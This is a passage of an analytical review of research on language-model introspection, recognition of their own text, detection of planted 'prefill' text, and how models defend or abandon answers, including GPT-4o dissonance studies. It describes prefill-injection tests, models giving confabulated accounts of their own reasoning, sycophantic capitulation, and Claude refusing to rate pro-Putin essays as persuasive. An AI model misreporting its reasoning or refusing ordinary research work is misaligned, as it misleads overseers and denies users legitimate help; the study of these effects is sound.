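The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the older models showed it to some degree. Lindsey compared the models at the layer and injection strength that worked best for each, which tends to exaggerate an effect measured on 50 trials. He also used only one form of the question. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such a mechanism exists than of how often it operates.

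Lindsey gives several criteria for separating introspection from confabulation, two of which are useful here. A report is grounded if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. It is internal if that influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. When a model in Shkolnikov's game explains why it secretly chose 7, its report isn't grounded, because there was no choice for it to depend on. When a model in Wu's experiment corrects the user, it may be right, but it could have learned what it chose by reading the earlier text. Lindsey's result meets both criteria, since the model's answer changed because of its activations rather than the text.

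But a model can check its real earlier states and still get the wrong answer. Opus 4.1 didn't write "bread", and it claimed the word as its own only because Lindsey had altered the earlier state it was checking. Its explanation for the word was then confabulation in the ordinary sense, so a single reply can contain both a claim that depends on the model's earlier state and a reason the model invented.

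It is also unclear what the model checks. It might consult a stored prediction of what it was about to say, which Lindsey calls its prior "intention". Or it might work out afresh whether "bread" is a natural response to the sentence, using a representation of the sentence that the injection has shifted towards bread. Lindsey describes these as two ends of a spectrum, and his experiment can't show where the model falls between them. *Can LLMs Introspect? (2026)* raises the related possibility that models that detect injected concepts are only sensitive to something irregular and report it, without representing their own state.

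Even a model with perfect access to its earlier state couldn't always recognise a planted word. In the hiring example, a planted "B" would fit that state as well as a "B" the software had picked. The model could in principle detect that "bread" was very unlikely, but it couldn't tell who had picked a likely answer unless the software kept a record.

### How models recognise their own text

Longer passages give a model more to go on, because many small improbabilities add up. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models react differently to their own writing even when nobody asks them about it. They measured how uncertain a model was about the next token, using entropy:

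$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it falls to 0.06.

Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the gap can't be explained just by one model's writing being easier to predict. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. The version of Llama 3.1 70B without chat training had no such gap, so the effect seems to come from the later stages of training.

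Part of the explanation is surprise, which for a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it in advance. A model's own text contains fewer surprising tokens, and G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising tokens tend to make the model more certain about what follows. When they steered Llama's activations towards the pattern for high surprise, the entropy of its predictions rose, so this pattern can change how certain the model is. But low surprise doesn't mean that the model represents itself as the author, since a memorised passage would also be unsurprising.

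They also found cases where a model does seem to settle on something before it writes. They gave Llama prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and sampled 50 replies to each. The chat model kept writing about the same few topics, while the version without chat training covered a much wider range. This is compatible with Shkolnikov's argument, because the preference comes from the prompt and is the same in every run.

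G. and Lindsey then tested whether Llama could report that its reply had been tampered with. They warned it that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the opening, and asked it to answer the question and then judge whether the opening was prefilled. For example, they asked it to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". In five subject areas, short openings like this led it to give "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

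As a model reads, it stores calculations for each token that later tokens can draw on. The researchers replaced the stored calculations for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis" and left the reply unchanged. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four of the areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. When Llama had freely chosen a food, swapping in the calculations for "Describe haggis" also made it falsely report a prefill. This worked in all eight areas they tried, though the timing varied.

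The replacement worked even after Llama had finished its answer and was about to assess it, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it assesses the answer. The comparison also doesn't depend on surprise. Changing only the part of the signal that carried information about surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, while changing the rest of the signal reproduced the full effect. Llama's greater certainty when reading its own text and its verdict about who wrote it therefore come from different mechanisms.

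G. and Lindsey interpret the stored calculations as the model's intention to write about a particular topic. But those calculations also record the question. If the stored question now reads more like "Describe haggis", a reply about pizza will seem wrong even if the model never planned a reply. The experiment shows that Llama compares its answer with something it stored earlier, but not whether that was a plan or the question. The experiment also used simple prompts and a model from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B.

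The reasons Llama gave for its verdicts are also doubtful. In one example, it correctly reported that its reply about a colour had been prefilled, explaining that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone. The instructions had suggested looking for changes in style. But the researchers could reverse verdicts without altering a word of the reply, so style can't have decided those cases. A model can apparently detect a prefill by one method and describe another, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers by one method and described a different one.

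In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harmless preferences, such as independent versus blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then planted text arguing for the opposite choice. They planted it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

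Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of the planted passages, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm. Under the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, it caught 95% of those in its reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how they asked. But noticing a plant and resisting it often came apart:

| Where the text was planted | Noticed it but followed it | Did not notice it but did not follow it |
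|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

In one case, the planted earlier reply argued for blockbuster games. When the user asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 chose independent games without mentioning that this contradicted the earlier reply. This looks a lot like what Wu's participants did when they gave reasons for their original choice while looking at the other one.

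Further tests by Wang and colleagues indicate that an unfamiliar style mostly affects whether the model notices that an answer was planted, while an unfamiliar preference mostly affects whether it returns to its usual answer. The model may do both without checking an earlier state, since it can judge style from the text alone and return to its usual answer by answering the question again from scratch. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) likewise found that ten open-weight models claimed as intended about a quarter of the replies whose openings had been planted. When the models disowned a reply, their reasons mostly concerned its content.

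## Defending or abandoning an answer under challenge

Researchers create a conflict by planting words in a model's reply, but in ordinary use a conflict more often arises when a user, a document or another model contradicts an answer the model actually gave. The same model may defend its answer (entrenchment) in one case and give it up (capitulation) in another. In Wu's study, models gave in to mild pressure at a median rate of 91.4%, yet models also defend answers they could recognise as wrong.

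An early example of the second kind comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). GPT-4 claimed that 9,677 was not prime, then explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime.) GPT-4 and ChatGPT committed to a yes or no in their first token more than 95% of the time, and often followed a wrong answer with a false explanation. The models could recognise these false claims when shown them separately, so the researchers argued that the models were keeping their explanations consistent with the first mistake. This problem has mostly gone away, because many current models reason before they answer. Nobody challenged GPT-4 in the example, so it doesn't show what a model does when someone gives it a reason to reconsider.

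### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this with two-turn questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In the second turn, the researchers told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question. This adviser's answer matched the first answer, differed from it, or was masked with "xx". The model then gave a final answer. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its accuracy and answers freely.

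The researchers also varied whether the model saw its first answer or "xx" in its place. Hiding the answer removes the model's only record of it, but the researchers still know what the model chose and how confident it was from the probabilities of the two options. They couldn't do this with a person, who would usually remember choosing.

The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model that answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. Across all conditions, it changed its answer an average of 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The cleanest comparison uses masked advice, which gave the model no new information. In that case, it never changed a visible answer, whereas the averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, meaning extra confidence in an answer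 because one has already given it. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, after adjusting for the advice.

Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and the advice masked, so the two-turn format wasn't distorting it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) tested 19 models on tasks adapted from human studies and also found that models may favour their initial choices when they evaluate options later.

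The bias is not strong enough to make models stubborn in general. These are the rates at which models changed their answer after the adviser disagreed, along with the size of the drop in confidence relative to the ideal drop (explained below):

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible | Drop relative to ideal, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
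| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models. When the advice was masked, it changed 35.2% of its answers if it couldn't see them, but only 0.7% if it could. When the adviser disagreed, seeing its answer hardly reduced how often it changed it. A fifth model, with 7 billion parameters, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when it disagreed, so the researchers didn't analyse it further.

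### How far contrary advice should move a model

A model that ignored contrary advice would be making a mistake too. To find out how much it should change, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer that updates by Bayes' rule. Let $p$ be the model's confidence in its first answer and $r$ the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, the new confidence in the first answer should be

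$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

Suppose the model is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. Then

$$p' = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

If a model is 80% sure of its answer and a challenge should lower its confidence by 17 points, it should end up at 63% and keep the answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. A fall that large would take the model in this example to about 37%, so it would switch.

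When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by only 1.095 times the ideal amount. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models are especially sensitive to contradiction. They distinguish this from sycophancy, where they say models usually give too much weight to agreement as well.

The two ratios don't show this on their own, because a model that defers equally to all advice can also look especially swayed by criticism. A model that always moved halfway towards the adviser's view would fall from 80% confidence to 40% if the adviser disagreed and rise to 90% if the adviser agreed. The fall is about 2.4 times the ideal one, but the rise is almost exactly ideal, because a model that is already confident has little room to rise.

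The halfway rule is too simple to describe Gemma, though, because Gemma mostly kept answers it was very sure of. An ideal observer switches only when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is, so it should switch when $p$ is below $r$. Gemma, with its first answer hidden, had much higher thresholds:

| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
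| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most convincing evidence that Gemma gave contrary advice too much weight. An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two options provides no information, and the prompt stated that 50% was chance. Gemma still usually switched unless it was at least 77% confident. The other rows support this conclusion only if the adviser is equally accurate on every question and its mistakes are independent of Gemma's, which is doubtful because Gemma was told that both models trained on the same data.

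A model can therefore be pulled toward both defending and abandoning its answer in the same exchange. Seeing its first answer raises its confidence, a contrary opinion lowers it, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. For Gemma 3 12B, these two errors happened to roughly cancel out, leaving its average confidence only about 9 points above the ideal when both were present. In the same condition, GPT-4o ended up 25 points below the ideal.

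### Whose answer it is

Kumaran and colleagues tested several versions of the explanation that the visible answer affects Gemma simply because it is in the context. To see whether Gemma was just copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so its answers still depended on the question. To test whether text in the context was outweighing facts learned in training, they also invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still changed hidden answers about twice as often as visible ones.

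When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference. This is the reverse of what one would expect if Gemma were treating the first answer as evidence. Seeing its own answer would then add nothing, because Gemma can work it out again, whereas another model's answer might contain new information.

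Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that the bias depends on how the prompt describes the answer. The new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. Gemma's own answer had come with no such warning, which may explain some of the difference.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, changed the label on an opinion the model had never given. They asked eight models about 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the answers on a seven-point scale. They then named a position that the model did not favour and described it as the previous answer of the model itself, of the user, or of another AI. They counted the model as adopting the position if it now gave it a higher probability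 than its original favourite:

| Model | "Its own" answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The effect was much weaker in the other five models. When the prompt described the position as their own, they adopted it 12% (GPT-5.4) to 42% (Qwen-3.7-Max) of the time, 5 to 27 percentage points more often than when it came from another AI. Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models, but their grouping is inconsistent. They count Phi-4 as newer here and as older in another experiment in the same paper.

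They also tested which words were responsible. Across four models, removing "your" from "Note that your previous answer was..." significantly reduced adoption of the position, but removing "Note that" did not. They conclude that the possessive causes the effect. This fits Qwen-3.7-Max, which adopted the position about as often with "your" alone as with both. But GPT-4o needed both, adopting the position 80.6% of the time with the full phrase, 24.2% with "your" alone and 13.3% with "Note that" alone.

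Next, Wang and Koch took the cases where a model had adopted the planted position and gave the model an argument for its original answer. GPT-4o still favoured the planted position 26% of the time, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86% for Qwen-2.5. They compare this to a person defending a commitment. But each counter-argument came in a separate request that repeated the planted position, so the model had no record of having adopted it. The result shows the label sometimes influences a model more than an argument does. To test for commitment, the researchers would have to continue the same conversation.

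The distance between the model's opinion and the new one also matters. When Wang and Koch argued for a position one or two steps from the model's own, the average answer moved 30–50% of the way there. At four steps or more, it moved only 7–24%. This pattern was mostly absent in a small follow-up on 17 factual questions, so it may be specific to moral judgements, where a nearby answer can be a reasonable compromise.

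They also had models discuss dilemmas with three copies of themselves that argued assigned positions. Two weaker models lost confidence steadily as more copies disagreed. The five stronger ones generally held out against a majority if one copy supported them, and three of them were more confident in that case than when everyone agreed. When all three copies disagreed, the stronger models' confidence in their original answer fell below one half in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the weaker ones.

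### Persuasion, backfire and immunity

In Qi and Lerman's experiment on health claims, the challenge came with evidence. The models saw their earlier assessment and its reasoning, so the set-up resembles Kumaran and colleagues' visible condition.

They call their measure Trust Elasticity, after the economist's measure of how strongly demand responds to price. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be a model's agreement with a claim before and after the challenge, on a seven-point scale. Let $a$ be the authority of the source and $e$ the quality of the evidence, each from 1 to 4. Then

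$$TE(a,e) = \frac{d\,(s_1 - s_0)}{a \times e}$$

The factor $d$ is +1 if the model started at 4 or below and −1 if it started higher, so a positive score always means movement towards the counter-claim. Qi and Lerman call a positive score persuasion, a negative one backfire and a score near zero immunity.

A model scores 2 if it moves two points because an anonymous Reddit user cites a small pilot study, but only 0.125 if it moves the same distance because the World Health Organization cites a large replicated trial. A complete reversal of six points would score only 0.375 in the second case. The average therefore mostly reflects reactions to weak challenges, and a model may score near zero despite a large shift after a strong one.

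The twelve health claims came in three kinds. Four were clearly false (5G signals break bonds in human DNA), four were overstated (vitamin C drastically shortens colds), and four were reasonable but put in absolute terms (stretching before intense exercise has no performance benefit). These were the average scores:

| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
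| Grok-3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.217 | 0.245 |

Qi and Lerman conclude that all four models were immune to persuasion on clearly false claims and open to it on the rest. This is right for Qwen, which no combination of source and evidence moved on 5G or on the claim that vaccines cause autism. But they count Llama's score on false claims as immunity, even though it is higher than GPT-4o's scores on the other two kinds of claim, which they count as persuasion. It would be more accurate to say that every model resisted false claims better than the other kinds, but that Llama did not resist them very well.

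Backfire was rare, meaning that the models seldom became more committed to a claim when someone contradicted it. Of the 48 averages, each for one model and one claim, five were negative, and the lowest was −0.16. Changing position was often sensible, since a model that has agreed with an absolute claim can soften its position without accepting the opposite. The ranking of the models is less certain, because each model wrote the counter-claims used against it, and some may have written more persuasive ones.

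Qi and Lerman then looked for an internal sign of which answers would shift. They had access to token probabilities for Qwen and Llama, and used the spread of those probabilities over the seven possible answers to compute two quantities. The first was the gap between the model's stated confidence and the certainty its probabilities implied. The second was how much the spread changed after the challenge. The size of the score correlated with the first quantity in Qwen ($r = 0.18$) and with the second in Llama ($r = 0.19$).

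Correlations this small account for only 3–4% of the variation. The suggestion that each model has its own characteristic sign is also fragile, because when Qi and Lerman used ranks instead of raw values, the second quantity predicted Qwen's behaviour better than the first (0.33 against 0.26). Kumaran and colleagues measured a different quantity, the model's initial confidence, and it was a clear predictor. The surer Gemma was of its first answer, the less often it changed that answer.

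### What models write when they learn they were wrong

In these experiments the model could still decide who was right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, removed that choice by telling models the correct answer and asking them to explain what had led to their own. Six models matched each of three handwritten exam responses to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" to an age and gender. The students were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote in a formal, hedged style and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets, so anyone relying on stereotypes would tend to match them incorrectly.

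The models rarely made excuses. Lee searched 603 explanations for wording that blamed the texts or the set-up and found it in four, three of them from DeepSeek V4. Some of the 603 explanations came from sessions in which the model had matched everything correctly, so the rate among mistaken models must be somewhat higher. A search for set phrases will also miss subtler excuses.

DeepSeek V4 also criticised itself most readily. It mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. Yet when the models saw the answers without any background, it had the lowest accuracy, at 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. It also had the highest average confidence, at 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, and mentioned stereotyping in 18 of 96 explanations.

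The difference between the models looks more like one of style than a result of how many mistakes they made. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek, at 25%, but mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations. DeepSeek may be right that it stereotyped, but it didn't need any insight into its own reasoning to say so, because anyone who saw its guesses next to the true ages could have reached the same conclusion.

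Each session started afresh, so Lee doesn't claim that DeepSeek failed to learn from its self-criticism. To test that, she would have to give it new texts in the same conversation. The study's results also depend on only three texts, and the signed originals have been lost, so nobody can check the ages against them.

Models can be less willing to find fault with a description of themselves. In an informal 2026 experiment, reported without error bars, a researcher gave five models instructions describing what they were, many with deliberate contradictions. One stated that the model's identity was a stable character and also that no such character existed. Each model then rated how much it would like to switch to each of several descriptions. Models generally preferred coherent descriptions, but the contradictory description a model had been given received the highest average rating in 36 of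 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12.

GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this, rating their assigned description highest in every set-up. GPT-4o rarely mentioned any contradiction. Grok criticised contradictions in the alternatives while calling its own, equally contradictory, description consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its description and often rejected it, but sometimes kept it and explained the contradictions away, for example by calling them "productive". Of these cases, this is the closest to rationalisation, because the model acknowledged the conflict and then gave a reason to accept it. But the description was presented as an instruction about the model's identity, so the model may have defended it because it was following instructions.

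## Does writing an essay change a model's stated opinion?

Wang and Koch told models that a position was their own previous answer. In an induced-compliance experiment, the model actually argues one side in writing before the experimenter asks for its opinion. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-4o with essays for and against Vladimir Putin. The model's opinion of Putin moved towards the side it had just argued, and moved further when the instructions said it could choose which essay to write.

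Psychologists have long treated the effect of choice as the distinguishing sign of dissonance in people, because those who chose to write an essay can't explain it by saying they were ordered to. The GPT-4o result therefore started a debate about what researchers can infer from a model's ratings, although it is no longer clear that choice has this effect even in people.

### The first study

In October 2024, Lehr and colleagues opened 150 chats with GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website, with memory switched off. In 50 of them, they asked for an essay of about 600 words on whether Putin was a good or a bad leader. They told the model, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write", but added that they already had some anti-Putin essays and needed more pro-Putin ones. In another 50, they said they had some pro-Putin essays and needed more anti-Putin ones. In the remaining 50, the control group,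 the model wrote about the normal distribution.

The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and asked it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. It rated his overall leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic policies and his vision, each from 1 to 7. They asked each question in a separate branch of the chat so that one rating couldn't influence another.

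GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 4.71 on average after writing an essay in his favour, 3.91 after one about the normal distribution and 3.17 after one against him. Its ratings of his impact on Russia averaged 4.57, 3.03 and 2.44, in the same order. Even after the favourable essays, its average rating of his leadership was between "neither good nor bad" and "slightly good".

GPT-4o sometimes described Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, but gave the number 3.5. Lehr and colleagues averaged the two values for their main analysis, but using either alone gave nearly the same result.

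### What an effect size of 3.8 means

To get one score per chat, the researchers put the four ratings on a common scale and averaged them. They report the difference between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin chats as $d = 3.775$. This measure, Cohen's $d$, divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread within the groups. For groups of equal size,

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

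where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the averages and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations. The leadership ratings had standard deviations of 0.453 after the favourable essays and 0.480 after the hostile ones, so

$$d = \frac{4.71 - 3.17}{0.467} \approx 3.3$$

Lehr and colleagues point out that effects of this size don't occur in research on people. The comparison is misleading because the spread of ratings means something different in the two cases. People disagree about Putin before an experiment begins, which raises the standard deviation and so lowers $d$, the difference in average ratings divided by the standard deviation. Fifty chats with GPT-4o are more like asking one person the same question fifty times and wiping their memory in between. If a group of people moved by the same 1.54 points but their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, $d$ would be about 1.

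Small pilot studies that the researchers ran beforehand show that $d$ can be a poor measure when a model's ratings barely vary between chats. In one, the gap in Putin's rated impact on Russia was 2.4 points when GPT-4o had no choice of essay and 2.9 points when it could choose. The gap grew by about a fifth, but $d$ more than tripled, from 5.9 to 18.8, because nearly all the chats in the choice conditions gave the same ratings. In a pilot about the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, all the chats after a freely chosen favourable essay gave him a 5 and all the matching control chats gave him a 4, so $d$ couldn't be calculated because the ratings in each group had no spread.

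The shift in points is easier to interpret and is still large. Lehr remarks in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) that 600 words don't usually move people's ratings of a public figure that far.

### Adding an illusion of choice

The second study had 900 chats, 150 in each of six conditions, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Half the chats used the earlier instructions. In the other half, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, for example by saying, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." In the pilots, they had found that GPT-4o's ratings varied between accounts and days, so they ran the chats in sets of six, one per condition, with each set on a single account and day.

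The difference between pro-Putin and anti-Putin chats was $d = 3.229$ under orders and $d = 4.179$ with a choice. The spread of the ratings was similar in both cases, so this increase isn't an artefact of the measure. These are the ratings in points:

| Question | After hostile essay, with choice | After unrelated essay, with choice | After favourable essay, with choice | Gap between hostile and favourable, with choice | Same gap, under orders |
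|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| Impact on Russia | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 2.08 | 1.53 |
| Economic policies | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| Vision | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Averaged over the four questions, the gap was 1.39 points when the model had a choice and 1.04 when it was ordered to write. The Harvard Gazette calls the effects with a choice "much larger", but the gap without a choice was about three quarters as large. Choice added roughly a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and only that difference needs a special explanation.

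The separate questions give some support to a dissonance reading. An essay should produce more dissonance when it contradicts the writer's view. In the chats about the normal distribution, GPT-4o rated Putin's impact on Russia as slightly negative and his economic policies as marginally effective. Choice strengthened the effect of the favourable essays, but not the hostile ones, on the rating of his impact. On the rating of his economic policies, it strengthened only the effect of the hostile essays. The results for vision don't fit this pattern. GPT-4o rated Putin highest on vision, so the hostile essays contradicted its view most there, yet choice made no clear difference. Four questions are also too few to put much weight on a pattern found only after looking through the results.

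### Better essays, or different instructions?

GPT-4o's ratings may have moved further when it had a choice because it wrote better essays. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on how favourable they were, how clearly they were written, and how satisfying their arguments would be to someone who already agreed. The researchers had wanted to ask directly about persuasiveness, but Claude consistently refused to rate pro-Putin essays as persuasive.

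The essays differed only slightly between conditions, and adjusting for the differences reduced the extra gap due to choice from 0.563 to 0.528 standard deviations of the combined score. The hostile essays were a little milder when GPT-4o had a choice, although its ratings afterwards were lower. This is fairly good evidence that the tone of the essays doesn't explain the effect. It is weaker evidence that their quality doesn't explain it, because Claude gave nearly every essay close to full marks for clarity. A more convincing test would place the same essays after both kinds of instruction.

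A bigger problem is that the instructions differed in more than the offer of a choice. The orders were blunter and left out the remark about which essays the researchers already had. One pilot allows a rough check. Lehr and colleagues queried GPT-4o from a program, through the API, and added a milder condition in which they told it that it had been randomly assigned one kind of essay. Having a choice widened the gap by 0.91 standard deviations compared with an order, but by only 0.52 compared with random assignment.

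GPT-4o had no choice in either comparison condition, so much of the larger figure may come from the wording of the order. Lehr and colleagues suggest instead that an order makes the lack of choice more obvious, which is possible. The pilot had about 20 chats per condition, too few to tell which explanation is right.

In separate branches of the same pilot, the researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it had chosen freely. It often answered that it had not, which was fair, since the request had told it which essay was needed. The researchers had expected this answer to counteract the effect, but the gap between the favourable and hostile essays was about as wide in these branches as in those without the question. This counts against the idea that the effect depends on the model representing itself as free, but it isn't decisive, because the result combines chats in which GPT-4o agreed that it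 had chosen with chats in which it denied it.

### How reliably the effect appeared

Lehr and colleagues ran twelve pilots, and GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay in every one. The effect of choice was less reliable. They report that it was significant in seven pilots and weak or unclear in the other five. Both pilots that asked about Putin's leadership style gave inconclusive results on choice, and the researchers don't know why.

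They also changed the instructions as they went, partly to make the effect of choice clearer. Preregistering the main study prevented them from picking a favourable analysis after seeing the data, but they had already selected the wording, so it doesn't show that the effect would hold with other wordings. The 900 chats give a precise estimate, but only for one model and one set of prompts.

The Harvard Gazette reports that replications with essays about El-Sisi and Chinese president Xi Jinping confirmed the result. In the January 2025 preprint, these replications are pilots with 10 to 20 chats per condition. In the first pilot about Xi, GPT-4o rated his leadership 2.35 points higher after writing a favourable essay than after writing a hostile one when it had a choice, and 2.18 points higher when it had no choice. The essay had a large effect, but having a choice made no significant difference.

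The effect of choice became significant for Xi when the researchers added a step that asked GPT-4o to agree that it had, or had not, chosen freely. The gap was then 1.95 points with a choice and 1.03 under orders. With the same step, the gap for El-Sisi was 2.67 points with a choice and 2.00 under orders. The pilots are quite convincing evidence that the basic effect extends to two other leaders, but in both cases the effect of choice appeared only after a prompt that drew attention to the choice.

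### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), by the same researchers, was published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its subtitle has "cognitive dissonance" where the preprint had "cognitive consistency". Three psychologists, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), replied in the same journal with *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argued that the results can be explained without dissonance or a self.

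The researchers repeated the first study in three variants. In each, the model wrote the essay in some conditions, as before, and the user's message supplied it in others. The first variant used the chat website and the second used the API. In the third, the researchers put the entire conversation into a single block of text and labelled each part as written by the model or by the user. Ratings of Putin shifted toward the essay's position in every condition of all three variants. The basic effect therefore doesn't require dissonance, because a model has no behaviour of its own to reconcile with its opinion when somebody else wrote the essay.

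Cummins and colleagues also object to the reasoning behind the second study. Lehr and colleagues had accepted that the tone of an essay might carry over into later ratings because the essay is in the context window. They argued that this carry-over would be the same with or without a choice, so the effect of choice must come from something more like a human drive for consistency. Cummins and colleagues reply that everything a model writes depends on its context, which includes the words that offer a choice, and that models often respond to small changes in a prompt in ways that people find strange.

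This seems right, and a model could even learn to treat choice as important without having a self. A reader learns more about someone's opinion of a politician if they praise him by choice than if they are ordered to. A model trained to predict what people write could pick up this pattern, and then give a "speaker" who chose to praise Putin a higher opinion of him. Outside observers made a similar inference in Bem's version of the 1959 experiment. Mahzarin Banaji, one of the psychologists who ran the GPT-4o study, told Harvard Gazette that a machine shouldn't care whether it acted freely or under instruction. But there is good reason for a machine trained on human writing to respond to the difference, though this may not explain the study's result.

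The criticism doesn't explain the most interesting result. Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study and never varied choice, so their experiments can't show why the effect grew from 3.229 to 4.179. Any result in a language model can be called an effect of context, so that label doesn't explain why this particular change to the context strengthened the effect of both the favourable and the hostile essays.

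They also go too far in denying that a model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma stuck to its own answers more than to another model's, and G. and Lindsey's chat models responded differently to their own writing. Authorship can therefore affect a model's responses even though the essay effect doesn't require it. An effect in every condition doesn't show that authorship made no difference, because ratings could move after both kinds of essay but move further after one.

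In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated the model as a person, because they had written that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance and that their results don't indicate sentience. Their original paper does say this, but the preprint also concludes that GPT-4o has developed the beginnings of a humanlike "motivational drive" and a functional analogue of a sense of self, which is a stronger claim than mimicry.

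The reply's abstract also cites new data that "invalidate" the critics' evidence, but it does not describe the data. To support the original interpretation, the data would need to show that GPT-4o's ratings change more after it writes an essay than after the user provides an identical one. Evidence that offering a choice matters only when the model is the author would be even stronger.

### Whether choice matters in people

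Lehr and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a well-established account of how people behave. A classic source for this account is an experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, published in 1983. They had college students write essays in favour of banning alcohol on campus, assuming the students opposed a ban, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Students who wrote voluntarily changed their attitude more than students who felt forced.

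In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a much larger study based on this experiment, with 39 laboratories and 4,898 participants. People's attitudes shifted after they wrote an essay against their own view, but presenting the essay as a free choice made no significant difference. The preprint on GPT-4o doesn't cite this study. It describes attitude change after such essays as well replicated and says that choice strengthens the change or is even necessary for it.

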